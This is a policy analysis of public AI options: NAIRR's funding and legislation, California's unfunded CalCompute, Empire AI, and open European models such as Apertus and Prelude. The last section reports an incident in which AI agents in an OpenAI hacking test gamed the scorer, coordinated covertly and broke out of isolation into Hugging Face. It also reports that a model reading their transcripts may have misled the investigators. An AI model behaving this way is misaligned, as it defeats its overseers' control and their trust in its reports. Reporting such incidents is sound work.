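A reported $400 million addition for NAIRR in fiscal 2026 does not match the budget records. The spending agreement specified $30 million for the pilot, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* gives the same figure for the bill the House passed. NSF's total budget fell by $310 million that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, so an extra $400 million for NAIRR would have required cuts of about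 $710 million elsewhere in the agency. The administration had asked for a much larger cut to NSF, of 57 percent.

NAIRR has some funding but no statute authorizing it, so a later administration could end it as easily as the Treasury ended Direct File. CalCompute, California's public cloud, is established in law but has no budget.

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in 2025. The new version let the programme accept private donations and no longer specified how much Congress should spend. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computer science departments, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* that donations were unlikely to make up for missing federal money and that NSF might have to pay for the programme out of the budget for its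 other work.

Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the bill on 29 April 2026. In June the House Science Committee took up the House version for amendment. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would create the permanent programme only if NSF's director decided that the pilot had succeeded, and would require the director to seek donated resources.

By then Obernolte also had a broad draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, which deals with state laws on AI development as well. Section 423 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would open NAIRR to private companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees. Users would get a free tier and could buy more at cost. A "significant percentage" of the computing time would go to projects on AI safety and security or other subjects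 in the public interest. Like the committee's text, the draft specifies no sum. Even if it did, it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

### Why the companies support it

Technology companies want the CREATE AI Act to pass. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, among its supporters. NAIRR differs from Direct File and city broadband mainly in that it takes hardly any paying customers away from its suppliers. A graduate student who gets $50,000 of free time on Azure did not have $50,000 to spend there. In the price model, she is one of the buyers who drop out at the private price, so private firms lose no sales when NAIRR serves her.

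The gifts also cost Microsoft less than their announced value, because credits are valued at their selling price and Microsoft pays only to run the machines. Microsoft also named the research topics in the Deep Partnerships. It describes its motive as a commitment to "broaden AI research and spur innovation", which may well be sincere. But the programme had also reached 6,000 students by early 2026, and the industry will want to hire many of them. NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* lists the company's business software among its contributions. Students who learn to use that software are more likely to ask for it at work.

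This looks a little like Free File, except that the NAIRR suppliers have no written promise that the government won't compete with them.

NAIRR's corporate suppliers might support it less if Obernolte and Trahan's draft became law with a large budget. NAIRR could then sell computing at cost to young companies with up to 499 employees, competing for customers that cloud firms want. With a small budget, it would have almost no computing to sell them.

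### The argument over dependence

The best-known criticism of NAIRR came from the left, before the programme existed. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study the social effects of technology, urged the task force to reconsider the idea. They argued that the government would have to license computing power from the same few companies whose dominance it said it wanted to reduce. Those companies also supply the tools researchers use, so the groups argued that public money would make them more central to science and harder to regulate. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, to research by lawyers, historians and community organisations, and to public oversight of AI.

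Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. After the pilot opened, Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still sceptical in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

Google and IBM replied that using several cloud companies would prevent a monopoly. Andrew Moore of Google said in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR* that none of the large AI companies thought a single firm should supply universities. Obernolte and Trahan's draft follows this advice and forbids exclusive reliance on one cloud provider. This doesn't resolve AI Now's complaint about the companies as a group, because a university that can choose between Amazon, Google and Microsoft still depends on the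 three of them.

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, which led the call for the programme in 2020, gave a better reply. In The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, Daniel Ho and three co-authors wrote that AI research was already concentrated in private companies and that doing nothing would make this worse. They wanted the government to buy commercial cloud credits only while it built its own computers. They said many universities had found commercial cloud services three to eight times as expensive as building their own systems. But the institute's director, John Etchemendy, had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. AI Now and Data & Society quoted him in arguing against the plan.

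The pilot has partly contradicted both sides. AI Now and Data & Society saw no way for institutions separate from the big companies to provide suitable computers in the short or medium term, yet university centres supply many of NAIRR's computers. The government has not paid the companies a huge subsidy either. They have donated a good deal of computing time, although they also receive public money through CloudBank. But the pilot does depend on the companies, which can stop donating. By March 2026 three of the six cloud suppliers were on pause, including Nvidia, the pilot's biggest donor at the launch.

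Ho and his co-authors proposed solving that problem with public computers, which cost far more than Congress has been willing to spend. At $30 million a year, NSF would need 25 years to pay for the first of the task force's three rounds of equipment.

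## CalCompute: a public cloud in law without a budget

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, would be a baseline option like NAIRR, but the law requires it to own its machines. By December 2026 California had not funded even the first step, a report on how to build the cluster.

### Two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in February 2024, as a minor part of SB 1047. That bill would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. CalCompute was meant for start-ups, researchers and community groups that could not afford large-scale computing, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for it.

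The safety rules divided AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them.

Li's opposition had little to do with public computing. She co-directs the Stanford institute that led the call for NAIRR, and when Wiener tried again in 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) quoted her warning that the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent" in support of CalCompute. The committee also cited a *Washington Post* report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

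The new bill, SB 53, at first contained only CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. In July 2025 Wiener added a lighter set of safety rules, drawing on a report by a group of experts Newsom had convened after the veto. Li was one of the group's three leaders. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed the first one.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates a temporary consortium inside the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to design a computing cluster, but it does not create the cluster itself.

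The design has to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it and help people use it. The statute doesn't specify an owner, but the consortium must make reasonable efforts to put the platform within the University of California. If the consortium proposes a contract with a technology company, it has to show that the deal fits these conditions. California therefore couldn't meet the requirement by handing out Amazon credits, as CloudBank does for NAIRR. This partly answers AI Now's complaint that public money would deepen dependence on the big cloud companies. Some dependence would remain, because the university may accept private donations for the cluster and the chips would probably come from Nvidia.

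The consortium has 14 unpaid members. The secretary of GovOps appoints eight: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly picks three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee picks the other three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. No seat is reserved for the AI industry, though a technical expert could work for a company.

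By 1 January 2027 the consortium must report on seven matters:

- the cloud infrastructure that already exists in California
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and where the money might come from
- who should govern it
- who may use it, and how to choose among projects
- the state's technology workforce
- any proposed partnerships with companies or other outside bodies
- how to give priority to existing public employees

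The consortium dissolves once it has reported.

The last clause makes the section "operative only upon an appropriation". Until the legislature provides money, GovOps need not appoint anybody and no report is legally due. The legislature had put the same condition into SB 1047, with a report due a year earlier. This condition lets legislators vote for a programme without deciding what to cut to pay for it.

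GovOps estimated that the consortium and its report would cost $2.5 million, mostly for contractors, but could not provide a breakdown. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the university's cost of running the finished cluster as unknown but potentially significant. Building the cluster would require a second appropriation, surely a much larger one.

### Who objected, and to what

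No company or trade group opposed the computing provisions on the record while they made up about half of the bill. Opposition arrived with the safety rules, as the Senate committee's analysis and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) show when read beside the August analysis:

| Hearing | What SB 53 contained | Opponents listed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CalCompute, whistleblower protections | None |
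| July 2025 | The same, plus published safety protocols and incident reports | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress; California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups unless amended |
| August 2025 | The same, plus outside audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million | California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet |

The Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 before Wiener added the safety rules.

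The later amendments also suggest that the industry's objection was to those rules. Between August and the governor's signature, legislators dropped the compulsory audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, but the computing provisions hardly changed from spring to autumn. This evidence is limited because committees list only the organisations that write to them, and a lobbyist who privately advised a budget negotiator to leave CalCompute unfunded would not appear.

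The list of supporters may explain more. In April it had 16 names, mostly AI safety groups, along with civic organisations such as Oakland Privacy. It included no unions or cloud companies. Only one supporter, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, was part of the university that was supposed to host the cluster.

### Why the money did not come

The state left CalCompute out of its budget during the May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026).

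The state's deficit can't be the whole explanation, because $2.5 million for a report is a trivial sum in California's budget. That April, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) considered the governor's request for $4 million a year, with no end date, for another GovOps programme, the California Education Learning Lab. In August the committee took up a bill that raised spending from the state's main fund by up to $100 million above the June agreement.

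In a deficit, it is still easier to postpone a new commitment than to end an old one. The report would have ended in a request for far more money, so a budget official had good reason to stop at the first step.

The case for industry influence is weaker. CalCompute as planned would threaten the cloud companies' sales about as little as NAIRR does, and those companies support NAIRR. Newsom's administration was comfortable buying from the industry, and in June 2026 it announced a contract for Anthropic's Claude at half price. The contract shows where the administration's attention was, but it doesn't show that a company had blocked CalCompute.

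CalCompute probably went unfunded because nobody with a large stake was asking for the money. The groups behind SB 53 cared a great deal about its safety and whistleblower rules, which took effect without an appropriation. CalCompute had no users who would miss it, whereas colleges and students supported direct student lending in 2010.

### New York paid for its cluster

New York's Empire AI, a shared computing centre for the state's universities, had funding partners from the start. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and legislators funded it in that spring's budget. The UC CalCompute Coalition describes it as a $400 million university consortium and the closest American counterpart to its own project. The state promised up to $275 million, 110 times what GovOps wanted for a report. The member institutions and private donors, including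 the Simons Foundation, promised the rest.

A non-profit consortium runs Empire AI. Its founding members include the state's two public university systems, SUNY and CUNY, and private universities such as Columbia, Cornell and New York University. The computers are at SUNY's Buffalo campus. The main users are researchers at the member institutions. So a start-up or charity with no tie to a member can't simply apply, as it might be able to do with CalCompute.

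Empire AI is only partly public, because private universities share control even though taxpayers provided most of the money. CalCompute's statute is more open and gives labour and consumer representatives a role in planning both the cluster and the rules for choosing its users. That openness may have reduced support for it. Each New York university knew it would get computing time, whereas the University of California might have had to share its cluster with everybody else. Two states are too few to test this explanation, and it also helped Empire AI that New York's governor had proposed it herself as a budget item, while CalCompute originated in a bill that California's governor had vetoed.

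### A consortium of volunteers

After the May decision, an independent group that had been working with GovOps formed its own consortium. "GovOps gave us their blessing," its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop. The group includes researchers from seven California universities, and Empire AI is also taking part. The group plans to publish a report by 1 January 2027 showing which institutions and communities have computing capacity, which need more and how they could share it.

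The UC CalCompute Coalition is a volunteer group, separate from the consortium described in the statute. It acknowledges that the official consortium cannot exist until the legislature provides money. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee have appointed nobody to it, so its labour and consumer seats are empty. Legislators may read the volunteers' report, but they don't have to respond to it.

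The group, which calls itself CalCompute after the cluster, also has very little money. It asked donors for about $13,700, roughly half of one percent of GovOps's estimate. Of that, $3,700 was for AI models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 was to rent computing power. It planned to study, among other questions, when owning computers becomes cheaper than renting them. The statute already calls for owning them, but legislators will want to know the answer before they fund the cluster.

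### A surcharge on testing

GovOps returned to CalCompute on 16 November 2026, in a report on AI safety that Newsom had ordered in September. It recommended a publicly owned and operated cluster where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and look for security flaws. To pay for it, the state would add a surcharge to the fees that AI developers pay to *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that the state will certify to check models for safety. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not include CalCompute among the four proposals it marks as new, which are emergency shutdown powers, baseline standards, compulsory outside oversight and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors.

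The recommendation's emphasis on safety testing narrows the project. SB 53 describes a cluster for research and for wider access to computing, and Wiener had promised one that would help start-ups build large AI systems. Romo welcomed the emphasis on testing but called it "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". He also wants communities to have some control over the technology. Safety testing may be easier to fund, though, because its benefits are simpler to explain to a legislature alarmed by AI agents that have escaped their test environments.

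The surcharge would free CalCompute from competing with schools and hospitals for general tax money, but it might not raise much. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that one outside inquiry into a hack used $400,000 of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for. If developers paid verification fees of that size and the surcharge were 10 percent, each fee would yield $40,000. The state would need 63 such fees to cover GovOps's $2.5 million, and 1,000 a year for ten years to raise as much as Empire AI did. Only a few companies build frontier models, so either the fees or the surcharge rate would have to be much higher.

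The money would also come slowly. California is due to certify the first verification organisations by 2028, and developers will have to pay them regularly only if the legislature makes testing compulsory, as GovOps recommends. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on safety legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A bill creating the surcharge could include the appropriation needed to bring CalCompute's statute into force. Opponents could argue that the surcharge is a tax, which in California needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

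If testing stayed voluntary, a surcharge would discourage some of it by raising its price. Compulsory testing would remove that problem but force developers to pay for CalCompute. Nobody in the industry objected to the cluster in April 2025, when it would have cost them nothing.

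## Publicly funded models: Apertus, ALIA and OpenEuroLLM

While California waited for a report on how to build a public cluster, universities and research centres in Europe were already training language models on public supercomputers. Switzerland released Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. Spain has built ALIA, and a consortium backed by the European Union released Prelude 9B on 3 December 2026. Anyone can download all three for free, but someone has to pay for the computers needed to offer them as a service.

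### How the Swiss built Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 chips at a time. About 40 percent of the text was in languages other than English.

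EU copyright law lets developers copy public web pages for data mining unless the owner objects in a machine-readable form, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to respect those objections. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the team designed Apertus to comply. Website owners usually object through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Many sites began to block AI crawlers only after earlier crawlers had copied them, so the team also applied the blocks in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web.

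The training method also makes the model less likely to recite its sources. At randomly selected points in each passage, the developers don't train the model to predict the next token. It doesn't learn the exact wording there, so it departs from the text if it starts to recite. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this prevented word-for-word copying even of passages repeated 128 times in training.

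Apertus's opt-out rules were harder to apply to the images in version 1.5. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual check removed about 2 percent of one collection of images and text. Keeping only websites whose robots.txt file the team had on record would have removed 96 percent. For some other image collections, no check was technically possible. Apertus therefore leaves out sites known to have objected, which is a weaker standard than having everyone's permission. The project still discloses far more than most commercial developers do.

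The team published the model's weights, code, training recipes and intermediate versions, a list of every dataset, and a charter that sets out how the model should behave. The licence allows commercial use.

Version 1.5 continues the training of the original models, adding 4 trillion tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. It can also take in images and speech and handle texts four times as long. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a university project. They gave the large model half the planned training because the next version needed the chips. They also discarded the small model's first run, partly because the launch scripts had missed much of the English, mathematics and code data, which was stored in staff members' personal folders.

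### Apertus beside commercial models

Xu and colleagues compare Apertus only with models whose weights are public. Several, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, come from big companies. Another, OLMo, comes from the non-profit Allen Institute and is as open as Apertus. The figures below are percentages, and every model answered without an extended reasoning step.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
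|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Specialist science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

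Apertus 1.5 is much better than its predecessor but still well behind two commercial models less than half its size. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing. It nearly matches the commercial models at following instructions. On questions about Switzerland, it beats OLMo but scores below both the American and the Chinese commercial models.

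The best evidence on how Apertus compares with closed models that customers pay to use comes from Liip, a Zurich digital agency whose chatbot answers questions from the city's website. Liip runs one version on OpenAI's models and another on Apertus, and automatically scores the answers that real users get. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that 59 percent of Apertus 1.5's answers were good, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's mid-2026 family. In the first half of the year, the figures were 40 percent for Apertus 1.0 and 70 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Apertus gained 19 points, but the gap shrank by only 2 because OpenAI's newer model also scored higher.

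When Liip put the same 20 questions to both versions, Luna gave the better answer to 6, Apertus to 2, and the other 12 were ties. Twenty questions is a very small sample, and the versions differ in more than the model. Each one first searches the city's web pages and gives the model the most relevant passages, but the Apertus version uses a different search component and Liip gives it half as much text. When asked who the mayor was, Apertus replied that the documents did not contain the name, which Liip blames on the search. The results therefore probably overstate how much worse Apertus itself is than Luna.

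### ALIA and Prelude

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built ALIA for the Spanish government. It trained the largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5, with particular attention to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. It released the weights under an open licence. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company with its own model, compared ALIA on a reading test with Google's 2024 model Gemma 2 and two other European models, but with no closed commercial model.

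Prelude comes from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, part of the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million hours of chip time on four European supercomputers. xAI's Colossus could supply that many hours in about four days using only the chips it had when it opened.

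OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes a model with 9 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna. The data covers 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of it, leaving a much smaller share for other languages than in Apertus's training data. The consortium published the weights, code, logs and most of the training data, and was still preparing the data from the last phase. It also supplied the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. The model was trained from scratch, but its design closely follows that of Qwen 3, a Chinese model from Alibaba.

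*Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, from the consortium's own charts, that Prelude beat the other fully open models of its size, including the small Apertus, in tests on German. Qwen3.5 9B was clearly ahead of Prelude on the German average, and the two were about level across languages. The consortium cautions that it did not specifically check whether the German test questions appeared in the training data.

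Several public bodies are paying for similar models at the same time. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that Europe's earlier single-language projects divided public computing among them, leaving none with enough to build a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM pools more of that computing and has begun work on a model with 32 billion parameters, but Switzerland and Spain still run their own programmes.

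### Why Prelude is not yet an assistant

Prelude is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. OpenEuroLLM checked early versions by having them continue unfinished sentences such as "The capital of France is". A base model may answer a question or add more questions, because a list of questions is also plausible text. Prelude has not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests, and the consortium warns against deploying it as a chatbot.

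Turning a base model into an assistant takes several more rounds of training. For Apertus 1.5, the developers first trained the base model on example conversations. They then had it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and rewarded the correct attempts. After that, they showed it pairs of answers to the same request and trained it to produce the kind that a judge preferred. The small model also had a final round based on the charter.

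Xu and colleagues tested the large model after each round. In one test, a judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model 23 percent of the time after the example conversations, 26 percent after the checkable problems and 59 percent after the preference training. The final rounds also made Apertus more likely to refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

OpenEuroLLM plans to release a version of Prelude with this extra training within weeks. People will still need somebody to run it.

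### Who runs the models

A server must load all of a model's weights into the memory of its chips before it can answer requests. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so Prelude needs 18 gigabytes and the large Apertus 140. The server produces each answer one token at a time. Keeping it ready costs nearly as much for ten users as for a thousand. Suppose it costs $10 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost $1 if the server is always busy and $10 if it is busy a tenth of the time. A new public service with few users would therefore pay more per token than an established company, even with the same model and chips.

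Liip pays roughly four times as much per token for Apertus as for Luna, so it gives Apertus half as much text for each question. Processing that text still costs about twice as much. The difference is all in inference, because the Swiss public has already paid for training Apertus.

Tan and colleagues describe open weights as "inert" without inference and the tools around it. They add that a company that runs its own model learns from millions of conversations, while conversations with an open model are spread across many hosts. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, the coalition behind the 2024 white paper, and has a professional interest in the conclusion, but the argument about inference is sound.

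Public AI, a non-profit organisation, opened the Public AI Inference Utility on 2 September 2025, the day Apertus came out, to fill this gap. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the utility as the official international deployer of Apertus. Visitors can use the small model without an account and the large one on the main chat site, and developers can connect their own software to the utility. It also helps host ALIA and EuroLLM, a European model separate from OpenEuroLLM's.

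The utility owns none of the large computers that run the models. Its partners supply the models and the computing power. They include public supercomputing centres in Germany and Australia, Amazon Web Services, Intel, and smaller cloud companies such as Exoscale. People from Amazon's cloud business in Zurich and from Intel built part of the software that serves the models. The utility's home page doesn't show how much each partner contributes or whether any are paid. Like NAIRR, the utility depends on companies that can stop contributing. If Amazon and Intel left, the models would remain free to download, but the public might lose its easiest way to use them.

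A government could also run inference itself. CSCS, which trained Apertus, now offers it to the Swiss academic community through its own service (CSCS, 2026). The University of California, San Diego built a campus assistant, TritonGPT, on open-weight models at its own supercomputer centre, which has since been chosen to run NAIRR's operations. The California State University system, which is also public, decided in 2025 to buy ChatGPT for its students instead of supplying AI itself.

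### Training, adapting or hosting

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive way for a government to get one. The computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. By that measure, the original large Apertus, itself tiny beside a frontier model, took about twelve times as much computation as Prelude.

Adapting an existing model takes much less computation than training a new one. Continuing to train the large Apertus model for version 1.5 took about 13 percent of the original computation. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and EPFL used it as one of the starting points for MeditronFO, a system for building medical models.

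Hosting an unmodified open-weight model requires no training. Portugal is a good test case because, since January 2025, its government portal has had a chatbot from a large technology company that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. For *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built a rival chatbot at the University of Lisbon from the same web pages. They stored the larger models at a quarter of the usual precision to fit them on a machine with about 48 gigabytes of chip memory, roughly the total of two high-end gaming cards.

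Their system finds the most relevant page titles, has the model check whether the question concerns public services, and then gives it up to three pages to answer from. The researchers wrote 146 questions, including some that no page could answer, such as how to claim money back for a tarot reading. They then rephrased each question in a wordier form to make it harder. They concluded that small local models can match the commercial service on such well-defined tasks. But looking up a rule on a government website is easy for a language model, so the result is little evidence of how small models would do on harder tasks.

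Hosting looks even better when the best open-weight models are considered. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Federico Magnolfi, who works at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. Raschka used test scores and Magnolfi gave a rough judgment, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them is large.

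The best open-weight models need far more than two gaming cards. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes even at the reduced precision that Branco and colleagues used. A ministry that wanted to stay three months behind the frontier would have to rent or buy a much larger machine, though this would still cost far less than training such a model.

This badly weakens one argument for public training, that good public services require it. A government can offer a better chatbot sooner by hosting a model that someone else trained. Confidentiality isn't a reason to train a model either. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with Apertus on its own systems, and the documents would be just as safe there if it ran Gemma or Qwen.

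Training a model adds knowledge of how it was made. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data a model learned from. Publishers, courts and regulators may want to know that too. A country that trains models also keeps people who know how to do it, and they would be hard to find quickly if companies stopped releasing model weights.

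### What reliance on Chinese weights costs

Moonshot cannot take back a copy of Kimi that a government has already downloaded, but the government would lose the next version if Moonshot stopped publishing weights or changed the licence. Tan and colleagues make this point about Meta, an American company, and it applies to any company. Without new versions, the government's copy would fall further behind newer models each month.

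The weights also reveal little about how a company trained its model. Tan and colleagues note that outside researchers can only observe what such a model does, and cannot check the company's claims about its safety. Testers could ask a Chinese model about Taiwan to see whether it answers as Chinese law requires, but they would have much more trouble finding a flaw that appears only in response to a rare phrase.

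Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders, so a government that chose it over Kimi to avoid Chinese weights would be using a model about three months less advanced. Among models small enough to run on a modest machine, avoiding Chinese weights may not mean accepting a weaker model. In tests reported by Xu and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 31B beat Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B on 13 of 19 and tied on one, although Qwen did better at coding. But a European government that switched from Alibaba to Google would still rely on a foreign company.

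Apertus and Prelude are much weaker models, but nobody can withdraw their published data and code. If their builders stopped, another public body with a supercomputer could use these to continue the work. This would be expensive insurance while weights remain free, but valuable if that changed.

### Which users a public model would suit

A public model limits private prices only if its unit cost is far enough below the private price to make up for any loss in quality. On the Zurich chatbot, Apertus costs more per token than Luna and gives worse answers, so it does not limit what OpenAI charges the city. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project when Swissinfo reported on the model's first year.

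Software companies would lose the most by switching to Apertus. It passes 70 percent of the coding tests, against 96 percent for Qwen, and Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy says it still trails other open-weight models at *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. These companies would need a very large discount to make up for the weaker model.

The case for Apertus is much stronger in translation. Binaghi says his company, Artificialy, often prefers it for work in Switzerland's four national languages, though the company has a commercial reason to say so. The tests partly support him. Before assistant training, the large Apertus averaged 52.3 percent on a set of multilingual tests, compared with 53.6 for Qwen3.5 27B, while the small Apertus was slightly ahead of Qwen3.5 9B. Ticino's migration office handles personal papers in many languages, so it needs the multilingual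 ability that is Apertus's main strength and doesn't need the model to write code.

Journalists at Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, use Apertus to prepare local political news and to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. They can check a passage against the transcript before publishing it, so using a weaker model takes them more time but need not lead to published errors.

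Researchers who study how models learn have no commercial substitute for Apertus. OpenAI doesn't sell intermediate versions of its models or publish its training data, so a better chatbot would be less useful to them than Apertus. They are a small group. Apertus has passed four million downloads, but its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of only about 70 outside deployments and just over 100 derived models. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

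A public agency with a narrow job, such as answering questions about passports or rubbish collection, may gain more from better search than from a better model. When a user asked how many people live in Zurich, the search component gave Apertus population figures from 2010 to 2013. Fixing the search would cost far less than training another model, and the agency would keep the benefit whichever model it used next.

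## What a public option could do for safety, accountability and access

Besides lower prices, most supporters of public AI expect it to make AI safer, give citizens some power over AI, and reach people whom AI companies neglect. Several of these aims need only computing time or data, which cost far less than building a model.

### Testing on the company's account

In July 2026 roughly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep each one isolated. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used a shared software store as a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack grew out of their joint attempts to learn how the scoring program worked.

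Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The evidence included some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in six days, so they used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Sol agents had also taken part in the incident and produced about a tenth of the main set of transcripts. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

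Public money could easily have paid for this inquiry, since NAIRR's $30 million a year would cover 75 at the same cost. The need will recur, because METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fifty inquiries at that price would cost $20 million, though most incidents are presumably smaller.

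But if the government bought the credits, it would be paying for a tool that was involved, and the money would go to the company under investigation. It would do better to run an open-weight model from another developer on public chips as a second reader of the transcripts. OpenAI would then have to let the transcripts leave its premises, though it allowed the investigators to publish only thirty snippets of the agents' raw reasoning.

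A public service would also have to be much faster than NAIRR. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. Anyone who applied to NAIRR that day would usually have had an answer by the end of September, a month after the investigators published their report. Testers need a reserve of chips available at a few hours' notice.

More compute would not have eased the stricter limits on the inquiry. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. How the agents acquired this behaviour in training was out of scope. The investigators could not run the unreleased model most involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They stand by those conclusions, but acknowledge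 in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

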